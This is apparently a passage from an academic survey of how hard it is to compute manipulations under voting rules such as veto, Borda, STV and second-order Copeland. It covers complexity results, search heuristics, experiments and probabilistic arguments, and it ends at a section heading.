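Conitzer and Walsh prove this for the veto rule by a reduction from Partition, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the reduction creates one honest voter of weight 9 who ranks a last, and four manipulators with weights 2, 4, 6 and 8 who want a to win. Candidate a has 9 last places, counted by weight, so b and c need at least 10 each. The manipulators' weights total 20, so they must split their last places evenly between b and c. Because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, they can do this by having the manipulators of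 weight 2 and 8 rank b last and the other two rank c last, and a wins.

The numbers 1, 1, 2 and 6 also add up to 10, but they cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. The manipulators' weights are then 2, 2, 4 and 12. The most even split of these weights is 12 against 8, so either b or c gets only 8 last-place votes and beats a.

However, manipulating the veto rule, like solving Partition, is hard only when the weights are enormous. Even for a coalition that holds ten billion shares, a program needs only a little over a gigabyte of memory to record every total its members can reach.

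The table compares the three versions of the problem, combining results from Menton and Singh with those from Conitzer and Walsh. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that the problem is NP-complete. The last column gives the smallest number of candidates for which the problem is NP-complete for a weighted coalition.

| Rule | One manipulator | Two manipulators | Candidates needed with weights |
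| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | easy | easy | never hard |
| Veto | easy | easy | 3 |
| Borda | easy | hard | 3 |
| Maximin | easy | hard | 4 |
| Copeland, half a point for a draw | easy | open | 4 |
| STV | hard | hard | 3 |
| Baldwin | hard | hard | 3 |
| Nanson | hard | hard | 4 |
| Ranked pairs | hard | hard | 5 |

The rules' order of difficulty differs between the table's columns. Ranked pairs is hard for a single voter to manipulate, but with weighted votes it needs more candidates to become hard than any other hard rule in the table. With weighted votes and three candidates, Borda is hard to manipulate and Nanson's rule is easy, so Nanson's eliminations help the manipulators in this case.

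Weighted coalitions are also a common test for rules that nobody has analysed before. *Skating System Unveiled* (Horn, Nüsken and colleagues, 2025) studies the rule that decides each dance in the final of a ballroom competition. The rule picks a couple whom a majority of the judges rank first. If there is none, it picks one whom a majority rank first or second, and so on, and it breaks ties by adding up the places. Making a favoured couple win is NP-complete for a weighted coalition, but stopping a disliked couple from winning takes only polynomial time. Conitzer and Walsh report the same contrast for Borda, maximin and the veto rule, whereas both problems are NP-complete for STV. The hardness result probably offers little protection against a corrupt judge, since a dance final normally has at most six couples and a judge can rank them in only 720 ways.

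### Ties, missing information and short ballots

A single ballot matters only in a close election, so the way a rule breaks ties can determine how hard the rule is to manipulate. Second-order Copeland was the first example, since Copeland's rule is easy to manipulate when a fixed order breaks ties but hard to manipulate with the second-order tie-break.

Conitzer and Walsh collect later examples. With three candidates and weighted votes, making someone the sole Copeland winner is NP-hard if a drawn contest earns no points, but easy if it earns any. If sharing first place is enough, the problem is easy when a draw earns a full point and NP-hard otherwise. The tie-breaking method also matters. Manipulating Borda is easy if the organisers choose among the tied candidates at random, but NP-hard if they draw a ballot at random and elect the tied candidate it ranks highest. STV is hard to manipulate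 under any tie-breaking method, because elections without ties are enough to prove its hardness.

Uncertainty about the other ballots can also make an easily manipulated rule hard to manipulate. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) studies a manipulator who knows only parts of the other voters' rankings. The "weak manipulation" problem is to decide whether some ballot would elect the target under at least one way of completing those rankings. For a single manipulator, this problem is NP-complete under Borda, maximin and Copeland (excluding the half-point case). It is also NP-complete under 2-approval, which gives a point to each voter's top two candidates, even if the manipulator is unsure about no more than four pairs of candidates on each ballot.

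The results for Borda, maximin and Copeland follow directly from the two-manipulator results. If the manipulator knows nothing about one other ballot, asking whether that ballot could be filled in so that the manipulation succeeds is the same as asking whether two manipulators could succeed together. A "yes" is of limited use in practice, because it shows only that the manipulation might work, not that it is likely to.

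Allowing voters to leave candidates off their ballots, as many real elections do, can make manipulation easier. At Dublin North in Ireland's 1992 general election, 12 candidates stood, the median voter ranked four of them, and only 8.3 per cent of voters ranked them all. Narodytska and Walsh, in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, show that the effect depends on how the rule scores a short ballot. If the first-ranked candidate under Borda keeps the full score and unranked candidates get nothing, a coalition of any size has a simple best strategy of ranking only the candidate it wants to elect. But if a ballot with k names gives only k points to the first of them, as when the Irish Green Party elects its chair, the manipulation problem remains NP-hard for two manipulators.

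Allowing short ballots doesn't change whether a coalition can manipulate STV. If a coalition can elect p with short ballots, it can also elect p with complete ones by adding p to the end of any ballot that omits p, and then adding the remaining candidates to each ballot.

### When preferences follow a line

Preferences are "single-peaked" when the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are on either side of the voter's favourite. For example, the rankings abcd, bcda and cdba are all single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d. Many manipulation problems are much easier to solve when preferences are single-peaked, provided that the manipulators' ballots must also be single-peaked on the same line.

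The veto rule shows why. With three candidates on the line a, b, c, no single-peaked ballot ranks b last, so a and c can at best tie with b. The manipulators no longer have to split their weights evenly, and the reduction from Partition fails. The reduction works again if the manipulators may cast ballots that are not single-peaked, because its honest voter already has single-peaked preferences.

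With single-peaked ballots and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Second-order Copeland, ranked pairs, Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, so they all elect that candidate. A manipulator who can work out the median can therefore predict the winner, but has nothing to gain by lying. This argument doesn't cover STV, which can eliminate a Condorcet winner who has too few first-place votes.

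### Rules built to be hard

Another approach is to modify familiar voting rules to make them harder to manipulate. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed adding one preliminary round. The organisers pair off the candidates, eliminate the loser of each pairwise contest, and apply the original rule to those who remain.

Adding a preliminary round of pairwise contests makes manipulating plurality, Borda and maximin NP-complete if the organisers publish the pairings before the vote. The proof resembles the one for second-order Copeland. The literals of a logical formula are candidates, and each faces its negation in the preliminary round. These contests are tied before the manipulator votes, so the manipulator's ballot decides which literals survive. For plurality and a formula with 16 clauses, the manipulator's preferred candidate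 p gets 66 first places. Each clause also has a candidate, who gets 64 first places, and four more voters rank that clause's literals above the clause candidate. Those four votes go to a literal if any of the clause's literals survives. Otherwise they go to the clause candidate, who then beats p by 68 to 66. So p wins only if the surviving literals satisfy every clause.

Conitzer and Sandholm presented this as an improvement on earlier results. They mentioned second-order Copeland only in a footnote, because they considered its hardness to be "driven solely by the tie-breaking rule". That is true of the version that uses the second-order score to break ties, but the version that uses the second-order score alone is also hard to manipulate.

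They also considered drawing the pairings at random after the vote. The manipulator then tries to give p at least a certain chance of winning, and this problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in NP. The result is weaker evidence that manipulation is hard than it seems, because in the elections used in the proof the manipulator has no influence on p's chances, and the whole difficulty lies in calculating them. A real manipulator could simulate a few thousand draws for each ballot under consideration and compare how often p wins.

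In a third version, the organisers reveal the pairings gradually as they ask the voters about one contest after another. The manipulator then has to plan over many steps without knowing the later random pairings, and the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Conitzer and Sandholm concede that the procedure is "quite complicated". A public election seems unlikely to adopt it. Even the simplest version of the preliminary round can eliminate a widely supported candidate early through an unlucky pairing. However, a Condorcet winner always survives, so if the original rule would elect one, the new rule does too.

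Edith Elkind and Helger Lipmaa generalised the idea in 2005 by combining entire voting rules. One of these hybrids runs two rounds of Borda, removing the lowest candidate each time, and then applies Copeland's rule to the rest. Many hybrids that involve STV or Borda are NP-hard to manipulate. Elkind and Lipmaa defended rules of this kind as the "most faithful manipulation-resistant approximation" to the originals. But voters have to understand two rules instead of one, and the eliminations can introduce a defect found in STV, where ranking a candidate higher can harm them. Davies and colleagues count this among the significant drawbacks of extra resistance. Other hybrids are purely theoretical, such as one that treats the candidates' names as numbers and uses their remainders on division to decide which of several voting rules applies.

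### Rules whose winner is hard to find

The 1989 proposal also requires that a rule's winner be easy to compute, and some rules are too complicated to meet this requirement. Lewis Carroll's rule is the classic example, and Stable Voting is a recent one. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit introduced Stable Voting together with a close relative, Simple Stable Voting. A website uses Stable Voting for public polls every day.

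Simple Stable Voting is based on the idea that if a would win the election without b, and a beats b, then a has a claim to win with b present. The rule goes through the ordered pairs of candidates (a, b), from a's largest margin of victory over b to a's heaviest defeat, and elects a from the first pair in which a would win if b were not standing.

Suppose that a beats b by six votes, b beats c by five and c beats a by four. The pair (a, b) fails because a would lose to c without b. The pairs (b, c) and (c, a) fail in the same way. The next pair is (a, c), with a margin of minus four, and a wins because it would beat b without c. This is simple with three candidates, but with more, each check requires applying the same procedure to a smaller election.

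In *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete*, Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid this nesting in general, unless every problem in PSPACE has such an algorithm. Their proof translates logical formulas into elections, where removing a candidate corresponds to choosing a variable's value. Each formula must hold for every value of some variables and at least one value of the others. They also give an example with 15 candidates in which Simple Stable Voting elects a candidate who wins only one contest over another who wins ten, so counting victories does not reliably identify the winner.

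Under such a rule, a manipulator cannot quickly check whether a proposed ballot works, and the organisers cannot quickly check who has won. This is less of an obstacle in practice than in theory, because a program can store the winner for every subset of the candidates. Dickey and colleagues report that this works for up to about 25 or 30 candidates, and 30 candidates have about a billion subsets. Few public polls have more candidates than that, so the organisers can usually still find the winner under a PSPACE-complete rule. A manipulator with only a few ballots to compare can use the same program.

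## Programs that search for manipulations, and how well they do

Bartholdi and colleagues conceded in 1989 that effective heuristics would weaken their proposal. Researchers have since written programs that look for manipulations under several NP-hard rules, including second-order Copeland. Many of these programs do well on the elections used to test them, but the ones for second-order Copeland leave out the part of the problem that makes it hard.

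### Two searches for second-order Copeland

Ramoni Lasisi published a search program for second-order Copeland in 2016. A year later, Lasisi and Lasisi restated it more precisely, analysed its running time and proposed a randomised successor. The 2016 program takes the manipulator's possible ballots one at a time and does the following with each:

1. Work out about half of every candidate's pairwise contests. Note the highest Copeland score so far, counting wins minus losses.
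2. Suppose that the target wins all its remaining contests, and work out the score it would finish with.
3. If this hoped-for score is no higher than the highest score so far, discard the ballot.
4. Otherwise, work out the remaining contests. If the highest final score equals the target's hoped-for score, report a successful manipulation.

Lasisi called this "branch and bound", which usually means a search that abandons a partial solution once no completion of it can be good enough. Such a search normally saves time by ruling out many solutions at once, such as every ballot that starts with b and then a. Lasisi's program tests complete ballots, so each test rules out only one ballot and saves at most half the work of counting it. Lasisi and Lasisi calculate that the program takes about k! × k²n steps for k candidates and n voters.

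Lasisi tested the program on random elections drawn from uniform, normal and Poisson distributions. It found manipulations in some of them, but performed worse with about eight or more candidates. Lasisi and Lasisi think the exponential running time partly explains why the larger elections seemed to resist manipulation. At eight candidates, however, the difficulty comes from the program rather than the voting rule. There are only 40,320 possible rankings, but the program recounts every voter's ballot for each one, which takes about 1.1 billion comparisons with 1,000 voters. Counting the other voters' ballots once, at the start, would reduce this to about 1.1 million.

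Working with near-tied pairs would shorten the search even more. In the seven-voter election described earlier, an abcd voter who wants c to win can put c first and then compare only two cases, cabd and cbad, while Lasisi's program would go through 23 ballots.

### The missing tie-break

A more serious problem is that the program never calculates a second-order score. Lasisi and Lasisi present this as a strength, because the target is supposed to win outright, without a tie-break. But the greedy algorithm from 1989 already finds outright wins in polynomial time. The elections in the hardness proof are difficult because the tie-break decides them.

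The printed test also fails to exclude ties. Suppose a voter in the seven-voter election whose true ranking is abcd wants to elect a. When everyone votes honestly, a ties with d on Copeland score but loses the tie-break. The program tries the ballot acbd and starts with the contests a–b, a–d, b–c and c–d. Each candidate wins one and loses one, so all the scores are 0 and a's hoped-for score is 1. In the two remaining contests, a beats c and d beats b. Now a and d share the highest score, 1, and the program reports a success. But d wins the tie-break by 3 to 2, and none of the 24 possible ballots elects a.

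The program can also miss outright wins, because a score that subtracts losses can fall. With five candidates, a rival might win its first two contests and lose its last two, so that its score rises to 2 and then falls to 0. A target that wins one of its first two contests and both of its last two finishes on 2 and may win outright. But the program has already discarded the ballot at step 3, because the best score the target could still reach, 2, did not exceed the rival's score at that point. Counting only wins would correct this.

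The randomised version tests rankings drawn at random. It accepts a ballot if the target has the highest Copeland score, alone or tied, and again ignores the second-order score. For a voter whose true ranking is abcd and who wants to elect a, it would accept acbd and acdb, although d wins with both.

Lasisi and Lasisi use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, to decide how many ballots to draw. They want the share of acceptable ballots in the sample to be within ε of the true share, except with probability ρ. This takes at least

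ln(2/ρ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of one percentage point and a 5 per cent risk, the answer is 18,445, however many candidates there are, which is why the method runs in polynomial time.

However, a program can accurately estimate the share of ballots that work without finding one. If one ballot in a million works, a sample of 18,445 will contain no successful ballots about 98 per cent of the time, and the program will estimate the share as zero, which is well within a percentage point of the truth. A 95 per cent chance of finding a successful ballot would take about three million samples. In the elections from the 1989 proof, a random ballot has an even chance of ordering each near-tied pair correctly. If the formula has 75 variables and one satisfying assignment, only one ballot in about 3.8 × 10²² works, so random sampling is no better than trying every pattern.

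Lasisi and Lasisi had not implemented the randomised version when they published it. Their work shows that some second-order Copeland elections are easy to manipulate, which was already known, but it gives no evidence about elections that the tie-break decides.

### Following the count in STV

Researchers have written much better programs for the single transferable vote. *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, gives one that follows the count instead of trying every possible ballot. The manipulator's ballot supports only one candidate at a time, and the names below that candidate don't matter until the candidate is eliminated. The program can therefore leave each place on the ballot open until that place affects an elimination.

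Suppose the next place on the manipulator's ballot is still open and candidate x would be eliminated without the manipulator's support. If one more vote cannot save x, x is eliminated and the place stays open. If it can, the program explores both letting x be eliminated and putting x in the open place, so that another candidate is eliminated instead. In the second case, the manipulator has no further choice until x is eliminated too.

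This last fact keeps the search small. Let T(k) be the largest number of steps the program can need with k candidates left. A rescue uses up one elimination, and at least one more must follow before the manipulator can choose again, so

T(k) ≤ T(k − 1) + T(k − 2) + 2.

Apart from the 2, this rule generates the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. With m candidates and n voters, the total time is proportional to at most (m + n) × 1.62ᵐ. For ten candidates, the exponential factor is about 123, compared with 3.6 million possible ballots. For twenty candidates, it is about 15,000, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots.

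Conitzer and colleagues also describe elections for which the search takes this long, in which the manipulator can delay every elimination by exactly one round. They expected the search to be much faster for most elections, because it branches only when a single vote can save a candidate from elimination. In a large electorate, that is unlikely to happen more than once.

Tom Coleman and Vanessa Teague published a method for finding manipulations by coalitions in 2007. With m candidates, n other voters and k manipulators, it takes time proportional to m!(n + mk), which increases far more with extra candidates than with extra manipulators. With 1,000 other voters and ten manipulators, the formula gives 126,000 for five candidates and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for fifteen.

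### Walsh's experiments

Proofs about typical elections often assume a simple distribution of votes and describe what happens as elections grow without limit. Walsh (2010) argues in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* that experiments are also needed, because real votes are correlated and real elections are limited in size.

For *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), his main study of STV, Walsh improved the program by Conitzer and colleagues. His version abandons a line of search when the target is eliminated, and stops as soon as it finds a ballot that works. He compared the two programs on elections with equal numbers of voters and candidates, in which every ranking was equally likely. The table gives average results on a desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 processor. A node is one stage of the count that the program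 examines.

| Voters, and also candidates | Nodes, original | Time, original | Nodes, improved | Time, improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 59 | 0.03 s | 13 | 0.01 s |
| 32 | 570 | 0.63 s | 55 | 0.09 s |
| 64 | 14,676 | 33 s | 963 | 3 s |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 109 min | 159,221 | 3 min |

For 128 candidates, 1.62ᵐ is more than 10²⁶, so even the original program ran far faster than its worst case. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, Walsh reported that each of millions of elections took at most a few minutes, and most took a few seconds. He conjectured that in any election with up to a hundred voters and a hundred candidates, a single voter can easily find a manipulation of STV or prove that there is none. Bartholdi and Orlin's proof gives a reason to doubt that this is true of every such election. The proof turns puzzles into elections, and a small puzzle gives an election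 with at most a hundred candidates, although with more than a hundred voters.

Conitzer and Walsh later wrote that the program could often cope with "hundreds of alternatives", but the largest elections in these experiments had 128 candidates, so its performance on larger ones is less certain. With the number of voters fixed, Walsh fitted a curve in which the work grows by only 0.8 per cent per candidate and less than triples over 128 candidates. The work grows much faster when voters and candidates increase together. Between 64 and 128 of each, the number of nodes rose 165-fold, or about 8 per cent per candidate. If that growth continued, an election with 256 of each would take the same computer between a week and two months.

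A manipulator would rarely gain from such a long search. The elections that take longest to search have many voters and many candidates, and one ballot can hardly ever change their result. The programs spend most of that time proving that no successful manipulation exists.

Walsh also checked whether STV manipulation shows the abrupt change associated with hard instances of other NP-complete problems. Random 3-SAT formulas, for example, are nearly always satisfiable when they have few clauses per variable and nearly always unsatisfiable when they have many. This change becomes more abrupt as the formulas grow, and the hardest formulas lie close to it. In STV, the chance that a manipulator could elect a randomly chosen candidate changed gradually, and the elections in the middle of the change were not especially hard. Two-colouring a network, which has a polynomial-time algorithm, shows the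 same gradual change.

Correlated votes made little difference. In one set of tests, the second ballot had a 50 per cent chance of copying the first, and later ballots were also likely to repeat earlier ones. The search was still easy with 128 voters and 128 candidates.

The evidence from real votes is limited. Walsh used the rankings that ten teams of scientists gave to 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and the ballots of a hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. To make larger elections, he drew repeatedly from the same ballots and copied the candidates, ordering the copies of each candidate at random. The hiring committee had ten ballots and three candidates, so a version with 128 candidates would contain over 40 copies of each person and would not be much like an election with 128 different people. These data support the claim that small real elections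 are easy to search, but exhaustive search could already handle three candidates.

The same program can handle a coalition whose members all cast the same ballot, because their votes act as one heavier vote. A coalition of about √n members, facing n other voters, had roughly an even chance of electing a randomly chosen candidate. The hardest searches involved smaller coalitions, which seldom succeeded. Coalitions whose members cast different ballots have more options, which makes the search harder, and Walsh left open whether they face a real computational obstacle.

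### Coalitions that recruit one more member

In *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) studied how badly the greedy method for Borda coalitions can fail. In this method, each manipulator in turn ranks the target p first and then the rivals from lowest current score to highest.

The five-candidate election from the last section illustrates the method. Two voters have cast the ballots cadbp and dbcap, a first place is worth four points, and ties go to p.

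| Ballots counted | a | b | c | d | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two voters' ballots | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| First manipulator adds pabcd | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Second adds pbdac | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Third adds pcadb | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

After two manipulators vote, b is still ahead, but after a third votes, p wins comfortably. Two would have been enough with the ballots pacbd and pbdac, so the greedy method needs one manipulator more than the minimum. Zuckerman and colleagues proved that it never needs more than one extra manipulator.

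The scores in the table suggest why. Each manipulator's ballot gives the four rivals six points in total, whatever their order. After two manipulators vote, the rivals' average is 8, the same as p's score, so p can win only if all four have exactly 8. A third ballot gives p four more points but raises the rivals' average by only 1.5, so p can win even if their scores are slightly uneven. In the general proof, Zuckerman and colleagues identify a group of strong rivals whom the greedy method always ranks at the bottom. No successful manipulation can leave p below this group's average score. The method keeps the group's scores close enough together that one more ballot lifts p above the highest of them.

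The theorem also covers weighted votes if the extra manipulator has at least as much weight as the coalition's heaviest member. The greedy approach has the same guarantee for plurality with a runoff, where the two candidates with the most first places advance to a second round. The guarantee is weaker for maximin, where the coalition may have to double in size.

This kind of guarantee depends on extra members never hurting a coalition, which is false for Copeland's rule. A coalition that can elect p may lose that ability by growing, because a new member has to rank one of every two rivals above the other, and this may turn a draw between them into a win that brings one level with p. So the proof for Borda does not carry over to Copeland's rule.

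### Better heuristics, and two rules that resisted them

The greedy method fills in one ballot at a time. "Largest fit", one of several alternatives that Narodytska and colleagues describe, first sets how many points each rival will get and then which manipulator will give them. In the example, two manipulators have the scores 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 to hand out to the rivals, two to each. Going from the largest score to the smallest, the method gives each one to the rival with the lowest total among those who have received fewer than two. The 3s go to a and b, the 2s to c and d, the 1s to a and b, and the 0s to c and d. All four rivals finish with 8 points, and the scores are easily arranged into the two ballots pacbd and pbdac. Such an arrangement always exists when every rival receives one score per manipulator.

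In infinitely many elections, largest fit finds a coalition of two where the greedy method needs three, but in others the greedy method is optimal and largest fit needs many extra members.

On average, the newer methods do very well. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's*, report that their heuristics found the smallest coalition in 99 per cent of the Borda elections they tested. They conclude that computational complexity may be only a weak barrier to manipulating Borda elections.

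Their heuristics did significantly worse on Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, which eliminate candidates by Borda score. Narodytska and colleagues had already tried five methods on these rules, some designed for Borda and others for elimination rules, and found both rules often difficult to manipulate. One reason is that the remaining candidates' Borda scores change after each elimination, so a ballot that balances the rivals' scores well in the first round may not do so in the second.

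These failures are weaker evidence than the successes on Borda, because finding a successful ballot proves that an election can be manipulated, while a program may fail to find one only because it searches poorly. With STV, for example, Coleman and Teague found that a simple greedy heuristic could not manipulate most random elections, but Walsh then solved almost all of his by letting the program go back and revise a limited number of choices. Searches of that kind should also fail on Nanson's and Baldwin's rules before anyone relies on those rules to resist manipulation.

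Holliday et al. (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, found that neural networks with limited information manipulated Borda easily but not instant-runoff voting, even though an ideal manipulator with full information could profit from manipulating both. The thesis *Towards less manipulable voting systems* introduces SWAMP, a Python package that measures how vulnerable voting rules are to manipulation by coalitions, in simulated electorates and in elections from real experiments.

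### Elections that stayed hard

Walsh (2009) did find a family of hard elections in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, which examined the veto rule with three candidates and weighted votes. Under this rule, the coalition has to divide its last places between two rivals. Walsh used a program for splitting lists of numbers into two nearly equal groups, and tested 10,000 elections at each setting. When the other voters chose whom to rank last at random, though, the program needed only a few branches, even for coalitions of the size at which success was most in doubt. Larger weights made no difference.

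This is because the coalition seldom has to divide its weight precisely. Suppose it wants c to win against a and b, and ties go to the coalition. If both rivals already have at least as much last-place weight as c, c wins anyway. If only one of them has less, the coalition can do no better than to have every member rank that rival last. The coalition has to split its votes only when both have less, and the exact split matters only if its total weight barely covers their combined shortfall. Walsh estimated that for a coalition of m members this happens with a probability of roughly 1/(√m × 2ᵐ). Trying every split takes about 2ᵐ steps, so these rare cases add little to the average time. He stressed that this was an informal argument, not a proof.

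The argument also shows where to look for hard cases. In what Walsh calls a "hung" election, all the other voters rank the coalition's favourite last, and the coalition has exactly twice their combined weight. The coalition can succeed only by splitting its weight in half. The search time rose steeply once the weights had about as many binary digits as the coalition had members.

Adding one independent voter of similar weight made these elections computationally easy again. In the Partition example from the last section, manipulators with weights 2, 2, 4 and 12 could not give b and c the 10 last places each that a needed to win. With a new voter of weight 6, neither of the following cases takes any searching. If the new voter ranks b last, the manipulators need to give b only 4 more last places, so the one with weight 4 ranks b last, the others rank c last, and a wins. If the new voter ranks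 a last, b and c need 16 each, but the manipulators have only 20 in total, so a cannot win.

Finding a manipulation in a hung election, as in other weighted veto elections, is hard only when the weights are enormous. Twenty manipulators can split their votes in about a million ways, which a computer can check almost instantly. With a hundred manipulators, each weight would need about 30 decimal digits for the problem to become hard.

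### Failures too rare to turn up in tests

Rothe and Schend (2013), in *Challenges to complexity shields against manipulation and control*, state that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem can be correct on all but a sparse set of inputs. A set is sparse if the number of inputs of each length in it is below some fixed polynomial in that length. The result also applies to exact programs, such as the one for STV, if they are stopped after a polynomial number of steps and an unfinished search counts as a mistake.

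Mistakes can still be extremely rare under this guarantee. If a heuristic fails on n^(log₂ n) of the inputs of length n, its number of failures grows faster than any polynomial in n. At 1,000 bits, however, it fails on only about 10³⁰ of roughly 10³⁰¹ inputs, or one in 10²⁷¹, which is too few for any experiment to find one by chance.

Ordinary testing can establish only much weaker claims. Walsh generated 1,000 random elections for each combination of sizes. If a program solves all 1,000 quickly, one can be 95 per cent confident that it would be slow on fewer than about three in a thousand. That is enough for a single manipulator, because a method that works 997 times in 1,000 is worth trying. But the estimate holds only for elections generated in the same way. Walsh found the hung elections by reasoning about Partition, and millions more random votes would probably not have produced one.

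## How often random elections can be manipulated

Researchers wrote most of their search programs for particular voting rules, so success against STV or Borda does not show that every rule is vulnerable. Somebody might still invent a rule that is usually hard to manipulate. Several theorems bear on whether that is possible, but most of them measure how often a successful manipulation exists, not how hard it is to find. Under a given rule, manipulation could be possible in half of all elections but require an enormous search each time, or be possible in only one election in a million but easy to spot.

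### Elections that only two candidates can win

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, gave a short procedure that works with any voting rule. One or more manipulators know the other ballots and can run the rule on a computer:

1. Fill in the manipulators' ballots in any way at all and see who wins. Call this candidate w.
2. Pick another candidate, x. Have every manipulator rank x first and w last, with the rest in any order, and see who wins.
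3. If the winner is anyone other than w, report both winners and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the next candidate. If w wins every time, report that only w can win.

With 100 candidates, this method runs the voting rule at most 100 times. It always finds every possible winner if the election meets two conditions. First, exactly two candidates can win, depending on how the manipulators vote. Second, the election is weakly monotone, which means that for any two candidates w and x, if the manipulators can elect x, then w does not win when they all rank x first and w last.

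Suppose that only w and x can win. When the procedure tries x, weak monotonicity prevents w from winning, so x wins. Therefore, a rule whose winner is easy to compute cannot be hard to manipulate in 99 per cent of manipulable elections if more than 1 per cent of them meet both conditions.

Weak monotonicity is difficult to object to, because if a ballot ranking x first and w last could make w win, ballots would no longer express support for anybody. Conitzer and Sandholm remark that a designer who accepts this can easily make manipulation hard, for example by counting a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem.

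They argue for the other condition on the grounds that the gaps between candidates' scores widen as the electorate grows. With a fixed number of candidates and n random ballots, the chance that one more ballot could decide between the top two candidates is of order 1/√n, and the chance that it could decide among the top three is of order 1/n. Among the elections that a manipulator can affect, the share with three possible winners therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

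Conitzer and Sandholm checked this by simulation. They assumed that the candidates have a correct order and that each voter ranks each pair correctly with probability p, starting again if the result is circular. At p = 0.5, this is impartial culture. For each setting, they drew 1,000 manipulable elections and counted how many certainly met both conditions. With three candidates, one manipulator and p = 0.6, the share approached 1 for every rule as the number of voters grew. The results were similar with five manipulators. At p = 0.5, the share still approached 1 or at least exceeded 0.7. With five candidates and p = 0.6, it approached 1 for every rule except STV, for which their test was very cautious.

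Conitzer and Sandholm did not test second-order Copeland, but some of their results carry over. With three candidates and no drawn contests, it agrees with Copeland's rule, which they did test. The numbers of wins are either 2, 1 and 0, in which case both rules elect the candidate with two wins, or 1, 1 and 1, in which case all the second-order scores are equal. With more candidates, suppose that a and b are nearly tied with each other and that each beats every other candidate by a margin the manipulator cannot overturn. One of them is then the Condorcet winner whatever the manipulator does, so every rule that elects Condorcet winners meets both conditions. Conitzer and Sandholm also counted the elections in which all such rules meet both conditions. The share approached 1 at p = 0.6 but not at p = 0.5.

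The seven-voter election from earlier fails both conditions. Depending on the manipulator's ballot, b, c or d can win. The ballot bcad elects b, but bacd, which also has b first and d last, elects d. Suppose the voter whose honest ballot is abcd uses the procedure and fills the middle places alphabetically. The honest ballot elects d, and so do the trial ballots for a and b. The trial ballot for c, cabd, elects c. The voter prefers c to d, so the procedure stops there, even though bcad would have elected b, whom the voter prefers to c.

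The elections in the 1989 proof also fail. If the manipulator ranks c first and the clause candidate K₁ last, K₁ still wins whenever its three literals win their contests. Because the procedure runs in polynomial time, such exceptions must exist unless P = NP.

The simulations show how rarely a manipulator can make a third candidate win. They don't show that the procedure saves much work, because the elections have at most five candidates and a single manipulator can try every ballot.

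Conitzer and Sandholm looked for ways around their result. One is to pick two candidates at random and elect the winner of their pairwise contest, which gives no voter a reason to lie. But a Condorcet winner among ten candidates would win only one time in five. Another is to keep any rule and banish every voter whose ballot could have changed the result, so that those voters no longer care who won. They prove that under any responsive rule, this could require banishing more than half the electorate.

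### The square root of the electorate

A manipulator who can recruit allies has a better chance of affecting the result, and the number needed is easy to estimate. Suppose that n other voters fill in their ballots at random. In the contest between a and b, each voter adds 1 or −1 to a's margin with equal probability, so each vote has mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent votes add up, so the margin has variance n and standard deviation √n.

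For n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 100 votes. The margin is below 100 about two thirds of the time and hardly ever above 300. A coalition larger than the margin can decide the contest by voting together.

| Coalition, facing 10,000 random voters | Chance that it can decide a given contest |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 200 | 95% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

With a million other voters, the standard deviation is 1,000, so a manipulator needs about 3,000 allies to be nearly certain of success. That is ten times as many as with 10,000 other voters, but only 0.3 per cent of the electorate instead of 3 per cent.

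In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) turned this kind of estimate into theorems about scoring rules, such as plurality, Borda and veto, which give a candidate a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. The theorems assume a fixed number of candidates and a growing electorate.

If the coalition grows more slowly than √n, the probability that it can change the winner tends to 0. This requires that voters choose independently and that the difference between any two candidates' scores on a single ballot vary by at least some fixed amount. The probabilities of the possible rankings may differ from voter to voter.

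One theorem covers coalitions that grow faster than √n but more slowly than n, and it requires all voters to draw their ballots from the same distribution. If two or more candidates share the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always elect any of them, and nobody else. If one candidate alone has the highest expected score, the coalition can almost never change the winner.

A candidate's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, n, while chance variation grows only with √n. If each of 10,000 voters prefers a to b with probability 52 per cent, a's expected margin is 400 votes, with a standard deviation of about 100. A coalition of 100 that supports b can then decide the contest in roughly one election in 750, compared with two in three when voters are equally likely to prefer either candidate.

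A would-be manipulator can therefore make a good guess about whether a coalition can succeed without seeing the ballots. Procaccia and Rosenschein give an algorithm that uses only the coalition's size and the distribution from which votes are drawn, and it is almost never wrong in large elections. The coalition can use a simple strategy in which every member ranks its preferred candidate first and the members divide their last places evenly among that candidate's rivals.

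### Whether the threshold applies to second-order Copeland

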